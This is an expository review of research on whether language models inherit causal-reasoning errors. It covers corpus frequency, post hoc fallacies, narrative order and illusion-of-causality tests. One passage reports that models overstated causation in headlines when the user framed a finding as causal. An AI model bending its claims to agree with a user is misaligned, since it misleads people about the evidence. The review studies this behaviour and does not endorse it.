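The search also misses any paraphrase not on its list, such as "cigarettes gave him cancer". Feng and colleagues tried to catch paraphrases with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, but the embeddings barely distinguished a statement from its reverse. For CauseNet, one version found 814 matches for the correct direction and 801 for the reversed one. The researchers therefore relied on matching phrases.

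These limits make it hard to tell whether a model has inherited its biases from human writers. The counts measure how often certain words appear in a certain order in the training data, regardless of who wrote them or why. If a model becomes more confident in a relation as its count rises, it could be absorbing what writers believe or responding to a familiar string of words.

### Frequency and the models' answers

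To test the models, Feng and colleagues asked "Does A cause B?", collected ten answers and took the majority. They used the share of "yes" answers as the model's confidence. When they grouped the relations by how often the correct statement appeared in the corpus, accuracy rose with frequency. Confidence in the correct statement fell as reversed statements became more common relative to it.

The very strong correlations are between averages for a few groups, which hide the variation among individual relations. For ConceptNet, the correlation between OLMo's confidence and the proportion of reversed statements is −0.98, but the rank correlation for the same groups is only −0.4, so one or two extreme groups probably account for much of the −0.98.

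The models also answered yes too often. With no worked examples in the prompt, OLMo answered yes to 88% of the correct ConceptNet relations and, judging from the precision that Feng and colleagues report, to about 73% of the reversed ones. With three worked examples, the rate for reversed relations fell to about 43%. Even with three examples, BLOOM answered yes to about 72% of both correct and reversed relations, so it could not tell cause from effect, although the correct direction appeared nine times as often as the reverse in its corpus. A model that answers yes when asked whether lung cancer causes smoking may therefore do so because it tends to answer yes, not because its training data contained that false statement.

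*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found identical accuracy on passages that were in the models' pretraining data and passages that were not. This result is still compatible with an effect of frequency, because one particular passage is much less exposure than a claim repeated thousands of times in different documents.

### Adding invented causes

The corpus counts show only a correlation between frequency and accuracy, and several confounders could explain it. People write most often about causes that are obvious or famous. A model may do well on those because other passages describe how they work, or because its fine-tuning covered them. The counts alone therefore don't show that repetition makes a model confident.

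Feng and colleagues therefore made up causal relations and fine-tuned OLMo on sentences that stated them, with each relation appearing 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Accuracy again rose with the number of appearances. They then kept the correct statement at 1,000 appearances and added 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 sentences that reversed it ("B causes A") or denied it ("A does not cause B"). OLMo's confidence in the correct statement fell as either kind became more common.

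Here the researchers set how often each statement appeared, so a statement's fame or obviousness could not affect the count. They had also invented the relations, so the change in the model's answers must come from the added sentences.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The experiment tested only four levels, and for reversed statements the rank correlation of −0.8 means that two neighbouring levels came out in the wrong order. It also used fine-tuning, in which a few thousand sentences can have far more influence than they would in pretraining on trillions of tokens. Its highest level, one reversed statement for every correct one, is much more contradictory than anything the strict search found in real text.

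Losing confidence is reasonable when the available statements are split evenly between "A causes B" and "B causes A" and nothing else is known about either claim. It becomes a problem when the false statements are common but other evidence could show that they are false.

Another of the group's tests shows that models do more than look up the most common statement. The researchers took true causal relations, such as soaking in a hot spring causing relaxation, and described situations where they would not hold, such as dangerously hot water. On one set of relations, GPT-4o answered yes to 87% with no description and 35% with an unfavourable one. OLMo's share fell from 90% to 62%, so the description affected its answers too, but they followed the general rule much more often.

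### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) offers a general account of how a model could answer causal questions from text alone. It starts from the causal hierarchy theorem, under which no amount of observational data can in general determine what an intervention would do unless causal assumptions are added. Yet language models, which are trained only on text, often answer causal questions correctly.

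Zečević and colleagues argue that the training text already contains the causal assumptions. A scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and work out that altitude affects temperature. A model can learn the same conclusion from Wikipedia, but only as an association between a question about altitude and the words that usually answer it. They call this a "correlation of causal facts" and call a model that relies on it a "causal parrot".

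They illustrate the idea with the finding that countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates per person. The correlation is 0.79, and national wealth is a plausible confounder. In their simplified version, three fair coin tosses determine whether a country eats a lot of chocolate and whether it has many laureates. It eats a lot of chocolate if the "wealth" coin and a second coin both land heads, and it has many laureates if the wealth coin and a third coin both land heads.

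- Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, the wealth coin must have landed heads, so the chance of many laureates is 1/2.
- If someone gave every country a lot of chocolate, the coins for laureates would not change, so the chance would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A table of countries supports the 1/2 but cannot show that 1/4 is the answer to the question about giving out chocolate. The statement that wealth explains both does show this, and a model could learn that statement without analysing any data. A model could learn the wrong answer in the same way from an article claiming that chocolate makes people cleverer. Zečević and colleagues think this is why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

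They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the fact and stating that fact minimises the training loss. Proving this would require finding the facts in the training data and showing that they are the lowest-loss answers. They consider that infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only whether models gave the right answers. Feng and colleagues get closer to finding the facts in the training data, because they could search the corpus and also add facts to it.

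Zečević and colleagues included the kidney stone data in their tests. The correct diagram has three arrows: from stone size to treatment, from stone size to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. GPT-4's diagrams needed 2.8 corrections on average, only slightly fewer than the 3 needed for a diagram with no arrows.

When asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, GPT-3 answered that the metal is, as many people do. When the prompt attributed that answer to "most people" and continued "but in reality", GPT-3 correctly completed it with "They weigh the same." The model could produce both the common mistake and its correction, depending on the prompt's wording.

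Other results are harder to explain as recitation. When told that one invented thing causes a second and the second causes a third, with names like "quab" and "blaong", GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly. It must therefore have had some general way of linking causal statements. It probably learned to do this from text too, but if a model can learn rules that work on new material, calling it a parrot no longer tells us much about what it cannot do.

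*Realizing LLMs’ Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that models' apparent skill at causal discovery is unreliable evidence of reasoning, because the standard test sets probably appear in their pretraining data. Zečević and colleagues similarly suspected that GPT-4's training data included some of their own questions, which they had published earlier.

### Learning from other people's experiments

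Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, replied to an earlier version of the parrot argument, objecting that text is more than a record of observations. People write up experiments, describe what happened when they changed something, and explain why. A programmer's account of fixing a bug, for example, records a series of interventions and their results. Those results are still experimental evidence when someone else reads them or a model trains on them.

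Their main experiment used an artificial system of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every round. An expert program first set each variable in turn and tested how this affected the others, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A second program, the learner, trained only by copying recordings of the expert. In every recording, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although a confounder could make the two correlated.

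Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act in systems where D was the main influence on E. The learner ran its own experiments, discovered the link and used it to earn nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules based on correlations. So it had learned a method for finding causes that worked on a link missing from all its training data.

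They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. The task was to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Four examples in the prompt covered two of these properties, and Chinchilla had to handle the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

In a related test, the rewarded object always stood out in all three properties, so the rewards didn't show which one mattered. Learners that also trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. An explanation can therefore determine what a learner infers when the data leave the cause ambiguous. Presumably, a mistaken explanation would mislead a learner as effectively as a correct one would help it.

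This is a good answer to the claim that a model trained on text can only repeat causal facts, but a weaker answer to worries about confounding. First, the learner had to be able to intervene when tested, because observing was not enough. A model that is given two percentages and asked which treatment works can't intervene. Second, the learner copied an expert that always experimented before acting. Human writers often skip that step, and a model that copies them might learn to skip it too.

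### Words about the world and numbers about the world

"Correlation" has had two meanings in this discussion. Smoking and lung cancer occur together in people, and the words "smoking" and "lung cancer" occur together in text. A model can learn the correlation between words directly from its pretraining text, but it can learn the correlation in people only as far as writers report it, and writers report what interests them. A model could see "smoking causes lung cancer" thousands of times in training without learning what share of smokers develop the disease.

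Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models have learned correlations in populations. They built 169 tasks from ten large sources of US data, including the census and health surveys. In a task on marijuana use by age, they ask "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. If it assigns 0.01 to "yes" and 0.03 to "no", its implied rate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%. They also ask the model for the percentage directly, and compare both results with the survey.

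They score each task as follows:

score = 100 × max(1 − D(model) / D(baseline), 0)

D adds up the gaps between the estimated and true probabilities, weighting each group by its share of the population. The baseline gives every answer equal probability, though in tasks that combine several characteristics it may instead always predict the more common answer. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the baseline, and 100 means its answers are statistically indistinguishable from the data.

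The best openly available models averaged 22 when the data were split by one characteristic and 17 when they were split by two to five. Asking for the percentage raised these scores to 41 and 33. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better, but still poorly. On the tasks that Plečko and colleagues used to compare them, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46, and no model did much better than that. The models' answers captured little of how rates differ between groups. When GPT-4.1 could search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, it scored zero again on all of them.

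Plečko and colleagues argue that this also limits causal inference. Adjusting for a confounder such as stone size requires accurate rates for each group. A model that has to recall these rates will often get them wrong, even if it knows which factors to adjust for. The problem does not arise when the question supplies the figures. A model can also learn that smoking causes cancer from a sentence, without knowing any rates.

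The results are evidence against one explanation of correlational shortcuts, that models learn the statistics of the world and mistake them for causes. Models that know population statistics this poorly are more likely to be relying on associations between words or on figures in the question.

### Beliefs and habits of inference

The experiment with invented relations is good evidence that a model can inherit a belief. False statements in its training data made OLMo less sure of the true one, and nothing about the relation itself could have had that effect. But these beliefs are mostly about the direction of causation, and confusing cause with effect is not the usual human mistake. People who credit breakfast with lowering blood pressure, for example, have missed a confounder rather than reversed cause and effect. The ConceptNet and CauseNet sets contain only accepted causes and their reversals,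 so the ratio could be twelve to one even in a corpus full of claims like the one about chocolate. Counting those claims would require a list of pairs that are correlated but not causally linked, and a way to separate claims from denials.

Testing whether models learn habits of inference from training data would require a different experiment. The sentences that Feng and colleagues added state a conclusion without evidence, so they could teach OLMo what to believe about one invented cause but not how to infer a cause from a correlation. To teach that habit, the added passages would have to report an association between two invented things and then either claim causation or look for a confounder. Researchers could vary the share of passages that claim causation and see whether the model makes more causal claims about other invented pairs as that share rises. Feng and colleagues' finding that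 models generalise poorly to new or rare causal relations concerns knowledge of particular causes, and a model without that knowledge could still apply a bad rule of inference to a new pair.

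## Learning causes from the order of events in text

Researchers can test whether a model has a faulty rule of inference by giving it evidence that doesn't state what caused what. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, used the order of events. If one event always happens before another, a reader can rule out that the later event caused the earlier one, but cannot conclude that the earlier event caused the later one. People often draw that conclusion anyway, a mistake known as the post hoc fallacy. For example, someone who takes a vitamin and then gets over a cold may credit the vitamin.

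The experiment used Llama 2, a family of models from 2023 that newer models now outperform. The experiment's design is still useful because it separates what a model learned in pretraining from what the experimenters taught it.

### A hundred invented events

Joshi and colleagues wrote a program that builds a small artificial world of 100 events, identified only by number. Three to six events have no cause, and each of the others has at least one, usually only one. The program also sorts the events into 12 types, which determine when and where they happen, and it always puts causes before their effects. The model never sees the causal graph, which records which events cause which.

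The program then writes scenarios, which are texts of a few sentences each. For each scenario it picks one or more causal chains that do not influence one another, draws pairs of events from them, and states how the two events in each pair relate. Some datasets contain only sentences about time, some only sentences about place, and some only counterfactuals, which state whether one event would have happened without the other. Another mixes all three. Each has 40,000 scenarios, of which 36,000 went into fine-tuning and the rest into validation. This scenario comes from the data about time:

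| Sentence | Mentioned first | Happened first |
|---|---|---|
| event67 occurred prior to event71 | 67 | 67 |
| event40 happened before event28 | 40 | 40 |
| event7 preceded event28 | 7 | 7 |
| event71 happened after event95 | 71 | 95 |

None of the sentences contains a causal word. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers compared three statements about a pair of events: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "event1 causally affects event", and recorded the probability it assigned to "2" as the next token. They averaged this over several phrasings of each statement and took the most probable statement as the model's answer. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The reported percentages for cause-and-effect pairs all correspond to whole numbers out of 108, so the test apparently used 108 pairs, and a difference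 of a few points could easily be chance.

### Whichever event comes first in the sentence

In the first test, each version of the training data mentioned the two events in a fixed order. One version always put the earlier event first ("X preceded Y") and the other always put the later event first ("Y followed X"). These are the shares of true causes that the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters identified:

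| Training sentences | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model did well only when the test sentence mentioned the events in the same order as the training sentences. Joshi and colleagues call this reliance on order of mention the position heuristic. After reading that event40 happened before event28, the model tended to prefer "event40 is caused by event28" to the reverse, because event40 had been mentioned first. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did the same.

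This probably has little to do with causes. When the researchers replaced the causal wording with neutral wording such as "X is related to Y", the model chose that statement 98.14% of the time if the order matched training and 0.92% if it did not. It had apparently learned which number follows which, and any sentence that kept the sequence scored well. In a run with an eighth of the training data, the effect was strongest for the pairs that appeared most often, as expected of a memorised sequence. Phrasing one training sentence in ten the other way round was enough to reduce the effect.

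The researchers suspect that pretraining encourages the heuristic, because writers tend to mention causes first. Llama 2's pretraining data is not public, so they searched the Pile, a large public corpus, for 40 familiar cause-and-effect pairs such as smoking and lung cancer. When the two terms appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time.

That is a modest majority, and some of it may have nothing to do with causation. One of the 40 pairs is HIV and AIDS, so the set phrase "HIV/AIDS" probably counts as a cause followed by its effect. The search also covered only causally linked pairs, and pairs without a causal link may have a usual order too. Even if the figure is right, favouring one order is a harmless feature of writing, not a mistake in reasoning. The figure also cannot explain a gap as wide as 92.59% against 1.85%, because the fine-tuning data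 used one order every time. A model's architecture can also favour certain positions.

### From "before" to "causes"

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of the order of events separately from the order of mention by including both "X preceded Y" and "Y followed X". All three sizes of Llama 2 chose "X causes Y" more often than chance, and the rate rose with size. With 108 pairs, each rate has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so the rise with size is less certain than the fallacy of inferring cause from the order of events.

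Another version of the test gave the smallest model only two options, that X causes Y or that it does not. When X came before Y, the model chose "causes" 71.29% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the question was whether the later event caused the earlier one, it correctly chose "does not" 76.85% of the time, so a simple preference for positive statements does not explain the first result. The model had learned the order of the events and correctly used it to reject later events as causes of earlier ones, but it also treated coming first as evidence of being the cause, which does not follow.

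Counterfactuals should have been much better evidence, because if Y would not have happened without X, then X was a cause of Y. Yet after training on counterfactuals, the model identified only 28.70% of the causes. This is no better than guessing, and the 70-billion-parameter model did no better. The wording may be partly to blame, since many human readers would also find it confusing. In one training sentence, for example, event84 is said to have no other causes, but the answer to whether it would still happen without event33 is yes.

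### What pretraining must have supplied

The fine-tuning data about time described one numbered event as coming before another but never mentioned causes. No web page explains what event40 leads to, so the model could not have been repeating a false statement from its corpus. It must already have connected "happened before" with "can cause", and it learned what those words mean in pretraining. A randomly initialized network trained only on these scenarios would never have seen the word "cause", so it would have no basis for preferring "can cause" to "cannot cause". Pretraining therefore supplied at least part of the step from the order of events to a causal conclusion.

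This argument does not show which text taught the model that step. It could have been text in which people commit the fallacy, such as testimonials for the vitamin, but it could also have been entirely accurate text. Causes come before their effects, and writers usually mention the order of two events because they think one has some bearing on the other. "The dam broke before the village flooded" and "the dam's collapse flooded the village" are both true. If the training data often contains both kinds of sentence about the same events, the model will learn that a statement about order makes a causal statement more likely, which helps it predict text but is a bad rule for inferring causes.

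These two possibilities would call for different remedies. Removing fallacious passages from the corpus should help if they are responsible, but would do little if accurate passages are. In that case, the corpus would need more passages about events that follow one another without any causal link.

Joshi and colleagues tried something similar in fine-tuning by adding explicit statements to the scenarios, such as "event10 can cause event12" for some linked pairs and "event6 does not cause event8" for unlinked ones. They then tested the model on linked pairs that these statements did not cover. It now answered "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y", so the added statements had changed how it treated other pairs too. This is better evidence for a learned habit than a count of statements in a corpus, although the researchers did not vary the share of causal statements.

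It is less clear whether the change counts as a repair. The tested pairs are causally linked in the hidden graph, so the old answer was true and the new one was false. The right response, that order alone cannot settle the question, was not one of the test's answer options.

### True conclusions from weak evidence

The main test of the fallacy has the same problem. Joshi and colleagues measured it only on pairs in which X does cause Y, so every answer they counted as an error was true. They counted these answers as errors because the order of two events does not show that one caused the other, but the model may have had other evidence that X causes Y.

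If A is the only cause of event B, every causal chain that contains B also passes through A, so any scenario that can mention B can also mention A. It can mention an unrelated event Z only when the program happens to pick a chain containing Z. Across 36,000 scenarios, sentences that pair B with A will therefore be more common than sentences that pair B with Z. The model could learn that A and B are associated and that A always comes first, which is better evidence that A causes B than order alone.

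In real data a confounder could produce the same pattern, but that almost never happens in this program's scenarios. The program follows a single path from each starting event, so two effects of the same cause appear in one scenario only if one comes after the other on that path. A model that treated association as a sign of causation would usually be right about these scenarios, although the text contains no indication that confounders are missing.

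Testing the model on unrelated events that have a fixed order would distinguish between these explanations. The training data already contain such events, because the program also writes sentences about pairs from different chains. If the model infers a causal link for these pairs as often as for linked ones, it is relying on order and will learn false causal relations. A drop to chance level would mean it was relying on association. The events in both kinds of pairs would also need to appear together equally often. The researchers had a set of unrelated pairs but report no result on it for the model trained only on temporal relations.

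The model trained on all three kinds of sentence correctly chose "no causal relation" for 47.5% of unrelated pairs and asserted a nonexistent cause for the rest. However, the sentences about place and the counterfactuals could have contributed to those mistakes.

The other result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. After training on sentences about place that always mentioned X first, the model chose "X causes Y" for 90.5% of unrelated pairs and "no causal relation" for 3%. But the scoring favoured the causal answer, because "X causes Y" always had the familiar order, while half the phrasings of "no causal relation" had the unfamiliar one. When the researchers mixed the order for every option, the model gave the correct answer 68% of the time.

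The same gap appears in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (2026), which compares texts whose sentences follow a chain of causes with texts whose sentences could come in any order. The paper acknowledges that it includes no texts in which events follow one another in time without a causal link, so it cannot distinguish an effect of causal order from an effect of any fixed order.

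### "Then" and "so" in newer models

Studies of newer models have mostly tested how they read text in a prompt, without fine-tuning them on new events. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) let models indicate that one event merely followed another. It joined each of 600 pairs of everyday sentences with "then", "after", "so" and "because", in both orders. Fifteen native English speakers rated each of the 4,800 results, and the connective they rated highest counted as correct, except where they found none of the four acceptable.

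The researchers checked which connective made the text most probable under each of five small open models. On average, this connective matched people's preference 89% of the time when they preferred "so", 70% for "because", 66% for "then" and 19% for "after". "So" was often the most probable connective where people had chosen "then". The low figure for "after" may partly reflect how rarely people write sentences in that form.

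GPT-4o did much better when asked to rate the sentences as people had. With four examples in the prompt, it matched people 83% of the time for "so" and 80% for "then", so little of the difference between the two remained. When it was wrong, it still tended to read a sequence as a cause. Because human ratings set the correct answers, a model that answers "so" instead of "then" is not copying these readers, but it could still be copying writers who use "so" loosely.

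The evidence on model size is mixed. In a family of Qwen models, agreement with the human ratings rose from 27% at 0.5 billion parameters to 68% at 32 billion, but in Llama 2 the post hoc fallacy increased with size. *CLEAR-3K* (2026) tested 21 models on whether one statement explains another and found that, as size increased, models went from rejecting too many causal links to accepting too many. Larger models may therefore recognise more real causes but assert more false ones.

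In stories, language models can be less inclined than people to treat an earlier event as the cause of a later one, which is the opposite of the post hoc fallacy. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) compared people's and models' answers to an open question about what had caused an event near the end of a story. When the story presented an early event as finished, all the models were much less likely than people to name it as the cause. The paper suggests that the models may lose track of events mentioned long before.

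### Stories told backwards

The position heuristic also appears without fine-tuning. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had models write roughly 2,500 short stories from causal chains of known structure. In one, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The forward version of a story describes the links in causal order. The reverse version begins with the fundraiser, explains that the wine tasting made it possible, and then mentions the exhibition. Both versions state every link explicitly.

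GPT-4o answered questions such as "Did A cause B?" very well when stories told events in causal order and much worse when they told them in reverse, especially when the causal chains were long. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples helped little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models had the same difficulty. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports a similar result in shorter texts, where mentioning the effect before the cause lowered some models' accuracy, particularly when the text only implied the causal link.

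This mistake differs from the post hoc fallacy because the reverse stories make clear which event led to which, and only the order of mention is misleading. Tests that don't vary that order can therefore overstate models' ability. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), which tests what models infer about invented things from connecting words, notes that ten of its twelve expressions for "earlier than" always put the earlier event first. A model could answer those items by picking the first event in the sentence, without understanding time.

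GPT-4o could nevertheless work out the reverse stories. When Yamin and colleagues had it write out the whole causal chain, and then read the answers off the chain themselves, accuracy was as high for reverse stories as for forward ones. The improvement disappeared when GPT-4o answered using both the chain and the story. Yamin and colleagues suspect that building the chain makes the model use the whole story, and that seeing the story again brings back the shortcut.

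*LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of the study, adds GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It did about equally well on forward and reverse stories. It also made a few mistakes on forward stories, which several older models answered perfectly, and the researchers take this as a sign that it was not using the shortcut.

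### When the story contradicts what the model knows

A model can also ignore a story and rely on general knowledge about the events instead. In a story by Yamin and colleagues, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which leads to happiness. The job therefore leads to happiness in the story, but a model that relies on general knowledge will answer that it doesn't.

They tested this more systematically with chains from CauseNet, the database of causal claims from the web. They first asked GPT-4o which links it would find atypical, such as one from stream bank erosion to higher prices. They then compared 100 stories containing such links with 100 without them, always telling events in causal order so that position could not affect the results.

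| GPT-4o's accuracy | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Read off its own chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written stories, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written stories, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o had to say what followed "according to the hypothetical narrative", so it should not have relied on its prior knowledge. Its mistakes resemble belief bias in people. In the fully invented stories, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the Llama models when the story conflicted with their prior knowledge. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done worse because they were trained on much more data. GPT-5 Thinking again did much better.

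The last column of the table overstates how well GPT-4o understood the stories. The prompt for that method required a single chain of all the events, in which each event causes every later one. The model could get the direction of a link wrong, but it could not deny that two events were linked, which is the mistake that prior knowledge encourages. It could make that mistake when asked directly. Some of its denials may also be defensible, because the first event in a long series of small causes is not always a cause of the last in any ordinary sense.

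The study also does not establish whether people take these shortcuts. For the 2026 version, three graduate students reconstructed the causal chains from 450 stories, with two students working on each. Both got the chain exactly right for 97% to 98% of the stories. But GPT-4o also does well at this task. Yamin and colleagues did not ask the students the direct questions that GPT-4o got wrong, so people might get those wrong too.

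## Judging a treatment that makes no difference

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how people judge cause and effect with the contingency judgment task. A participant reads a series of patient records, each giving only whether the patient took a medicine and whether the patient recovered. The participant then rates how effective the medicine is, usually from 0 to 100. The standard measure of contingency, or how far the outcome depends on the supposed cause, is:

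ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause)

Suppose that 15 of 20 treated patients recover, and so do 15 of 20 untreated patients. ΔP, the difference between the two recovery rates, is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, which is called a null contingency. The records give no reason to think that the medicine works, but people often rate its effectiveness at around 50 out of 100. Psychologists call this mistake the illusion of causality. It goes further than confounding-blind inference, because the data contain no correlation to misread.

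Some researchers prefer a measure called Power PC, which divides ΔP by the share of untreated patients who did not recover. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) traces the two measures to different assumptions about how a cause combines with background causes. Both measures are zero when treated and untreated patients recover at the same rate, so the choice between them doesn't matter here.

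### Why an ineffective medicine looks effective

*Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler rules that many people use instead of ΔP. The table applies some of these rules to the 40 patients above and to the 32 patients in the paper's first experiment. Of those 32, 24 took a substance for headaches and 8 did not, and 75% of each group recovered.

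| Rule | 20 treated, 20 untreated | 24 treated, 8 untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Count treated patients who recovered | 15 | 18 |
| Subtract treated patients who did not recover | 15 − 5 = 10 | 18 − 6 = 12 |
| Subtract cases that contradict the claim from cases that fit it | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| ΔP | 0 | 0 |

The first two rules leave out untreated patients, so they make any medicine look effective if the illness usually clears up by itself. The third counts untreated patients who stayed ill as support for the medicine. It works when the treated and untreated groups are the same size, but fails when most patients take the medicine and most recover. People's ratings of the medicine also rise under these conditions. *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes* explains that a frequent cause and a frequent outcome will often coincide by chance.

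The format of the data also affects how people rate a treatment. Barreiro and colleagues showed 256 people data on the same 32 patients in one of four formats. The average rating was 59 for records shown one at a time, 54 for a table of numbers, 45 for a table of icons and 40 for a tree diagram. With the icons and the tree, people tended to split into those who saw that the substance did nothing and those who still rated it highly.

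A high rating could be reasonable if participants suspect a confounder. The psychologist Peter Lovibond and colleagues pointed out that the instructions rarely explain why some patients took the drug. If doctors gave it only to the sickest, equal recovery rates would suggest that it helped. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia tested this in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated* (2025). They told half of 260 participants that a coin toss decided who got the drug. That half's average rating was 54.5, against 52.5 for the others. A second experiment also explained the purpose of random assignment and excluded anyone who failed a question about it, but the averages were still 50.5 and 48.0.

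In the first experiment, 58% of participants attributed treated patients' recoveries both to the drug and to whatever had cured the untreated patients. The 24% who credited only the other cause gave the drug lower ratings. A specific alternative explanation may help more than a general principle. In an earlier study that Barreiro and colleagues cite, people offered less for a multivitamin after reading that modern diets already supply enough vitamins.

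### A thousand medicines that do nothing

Carro, Mester and colleagues gave this task to GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025). They made 100 treatment-condition pairs of four kinds: invented names such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn", placeholders such as "Medicine Y", alternative treatments such as acupuncture, and established drugs such as paracetamol for fever. They used a program to generate ten null-contingency scenarios for each pair, each listing 20 to 100 patients.

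For the invented and placeholder medicines, the prompt asked the model to imagine being a hospital doctor and described the medicine as experimental and not yet thoroughly validated. The model had to rate its effectiveness from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), with 50 meaning "quite effective", and reply with only the number. Carro and colleagues counted any answer above 0 as some degree of illusion. These are the results for ten answers to each scenario at a temperature of 1:

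| | GPT-4o-Mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 75.7 | 40.5 | 33.1 |
| Median rating | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 11.4 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Scored zero | 0% | 4.6% | 20.5% |

All three models usually rated a useless medicine as at least somewhat effective, but only GPT-4o-Mini gave clearly higher ratings than people do. The other two models' averages were at or below the human averages of 40 to 59 in experiments by Barreiro and colleagues. Carro and colleagues ran no human group and warn against comparing the models with people directly, because people in such experiments normally see the patients one at a time.

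They also suggest that Gemini's zeros may reflect uncertainty about how to respond rather than a stable rule, but their own figures count against this. The 20.5% seems to be the share of scenarios in which all ten answers were zero, since the same analysis gives GPT-4o-Mini a median of 75.7, which looks like an average of several answers. In a single run at default settings, 28.5% of Gemini's answers were zero. If those zeros fell at random, all ten answers would be zero in only about four scenarios in a million. Gemini therefore seems to have consistently recognised the null contingency in about a fifth of the scenarios, though the paper does not identify what those scenarios had in common.

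### Headlines about spurious correlations

The same group, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, had already tested the three models on a writing task in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024). They used a website that lists correlations with no plausible causal explanation to collect 100 abstracts about them. They then asked each model to write news headlines for the abstracts as a journalist would. Gemini made a causal claim in 34% of its headlines and GPT-4o-Mini in 35%, including claims hedged with words such as "may". Claude had the lowest rate, close to the 22% that Yu, Wang and colleagues found in press releases written by people.

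In a second version of the prompt, the user mistakenly described the finding as causal. All three models then wrote causal headlines more often. Carro and colleagues report an increase of 17% for GPT-4o-Mini and smaller ones for the others. Even with this prompt, Claude wrote causal headlines less often than the other two had without it. Part of a model's causal overstatement can therefore come from agreeing with the user rather than from misreading the evidence.

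Two months later, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, repeated the headline task with 1,000 abstracts and added the medical ratings. (Their ratings match the default-settings results in the 2025 paper to the second decimal, so both papers evidently report the same run.)

| | Causal headlines, as journalist | Causal headlines, as researcher | Mean medical rating | Ratings of zero |
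|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 35.4% | 30.1% | 75.2 | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% | 33.8 | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% | 43.5 | 12.1% |

Some abstracts included the warning that correlation does not imply causation. When writing the journalist's headlines, GPT-4o-Mini produced slightly more causal ones for these abstracts than for abstracts with causal wording. Claude responded more sensibly, as 86% of its headlines were correlational when the abstract had the warning, compared with 72% when it used causal wording.

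The headlines are hard to interpret. One example of a direct causal claim, "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", reads as a joke. The 22% figure for people comes from press releases about real health research, where causal claims are far more believable.

### Why the ratings look worse than the headlines

Carro and colleagues concluded that the models' headlines were about as biased as people's writing, or less so, while their ratings were much more biased. They reasoned that journalists overstate findings in text, so a model can inherit the habit from its corpus. People usually develop illusions about medicines through experience, which a model doesn't have, so the researchers expected the models to do well on the patient records. When the models did badly, the researchers concluded that the models had relied on the familiar parts of the prompt instead of the data.

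However, text also contains many secondhand experiences, such as testimonials from people who took a pill and felt better, so a model could have inherited this illusion too. The two scores also measure different things. A headline that "links" two things counts as correct, but a rating of 10 counts as an illusion. If any suggestion of a connection had counted as an error in both tasks, the headline results would have looked far worse. The ranking of the models also changes between the tasks, with Claude doing best on headlines and Gemini on ratings, which a single tendency to see causes everywhere would not produce.

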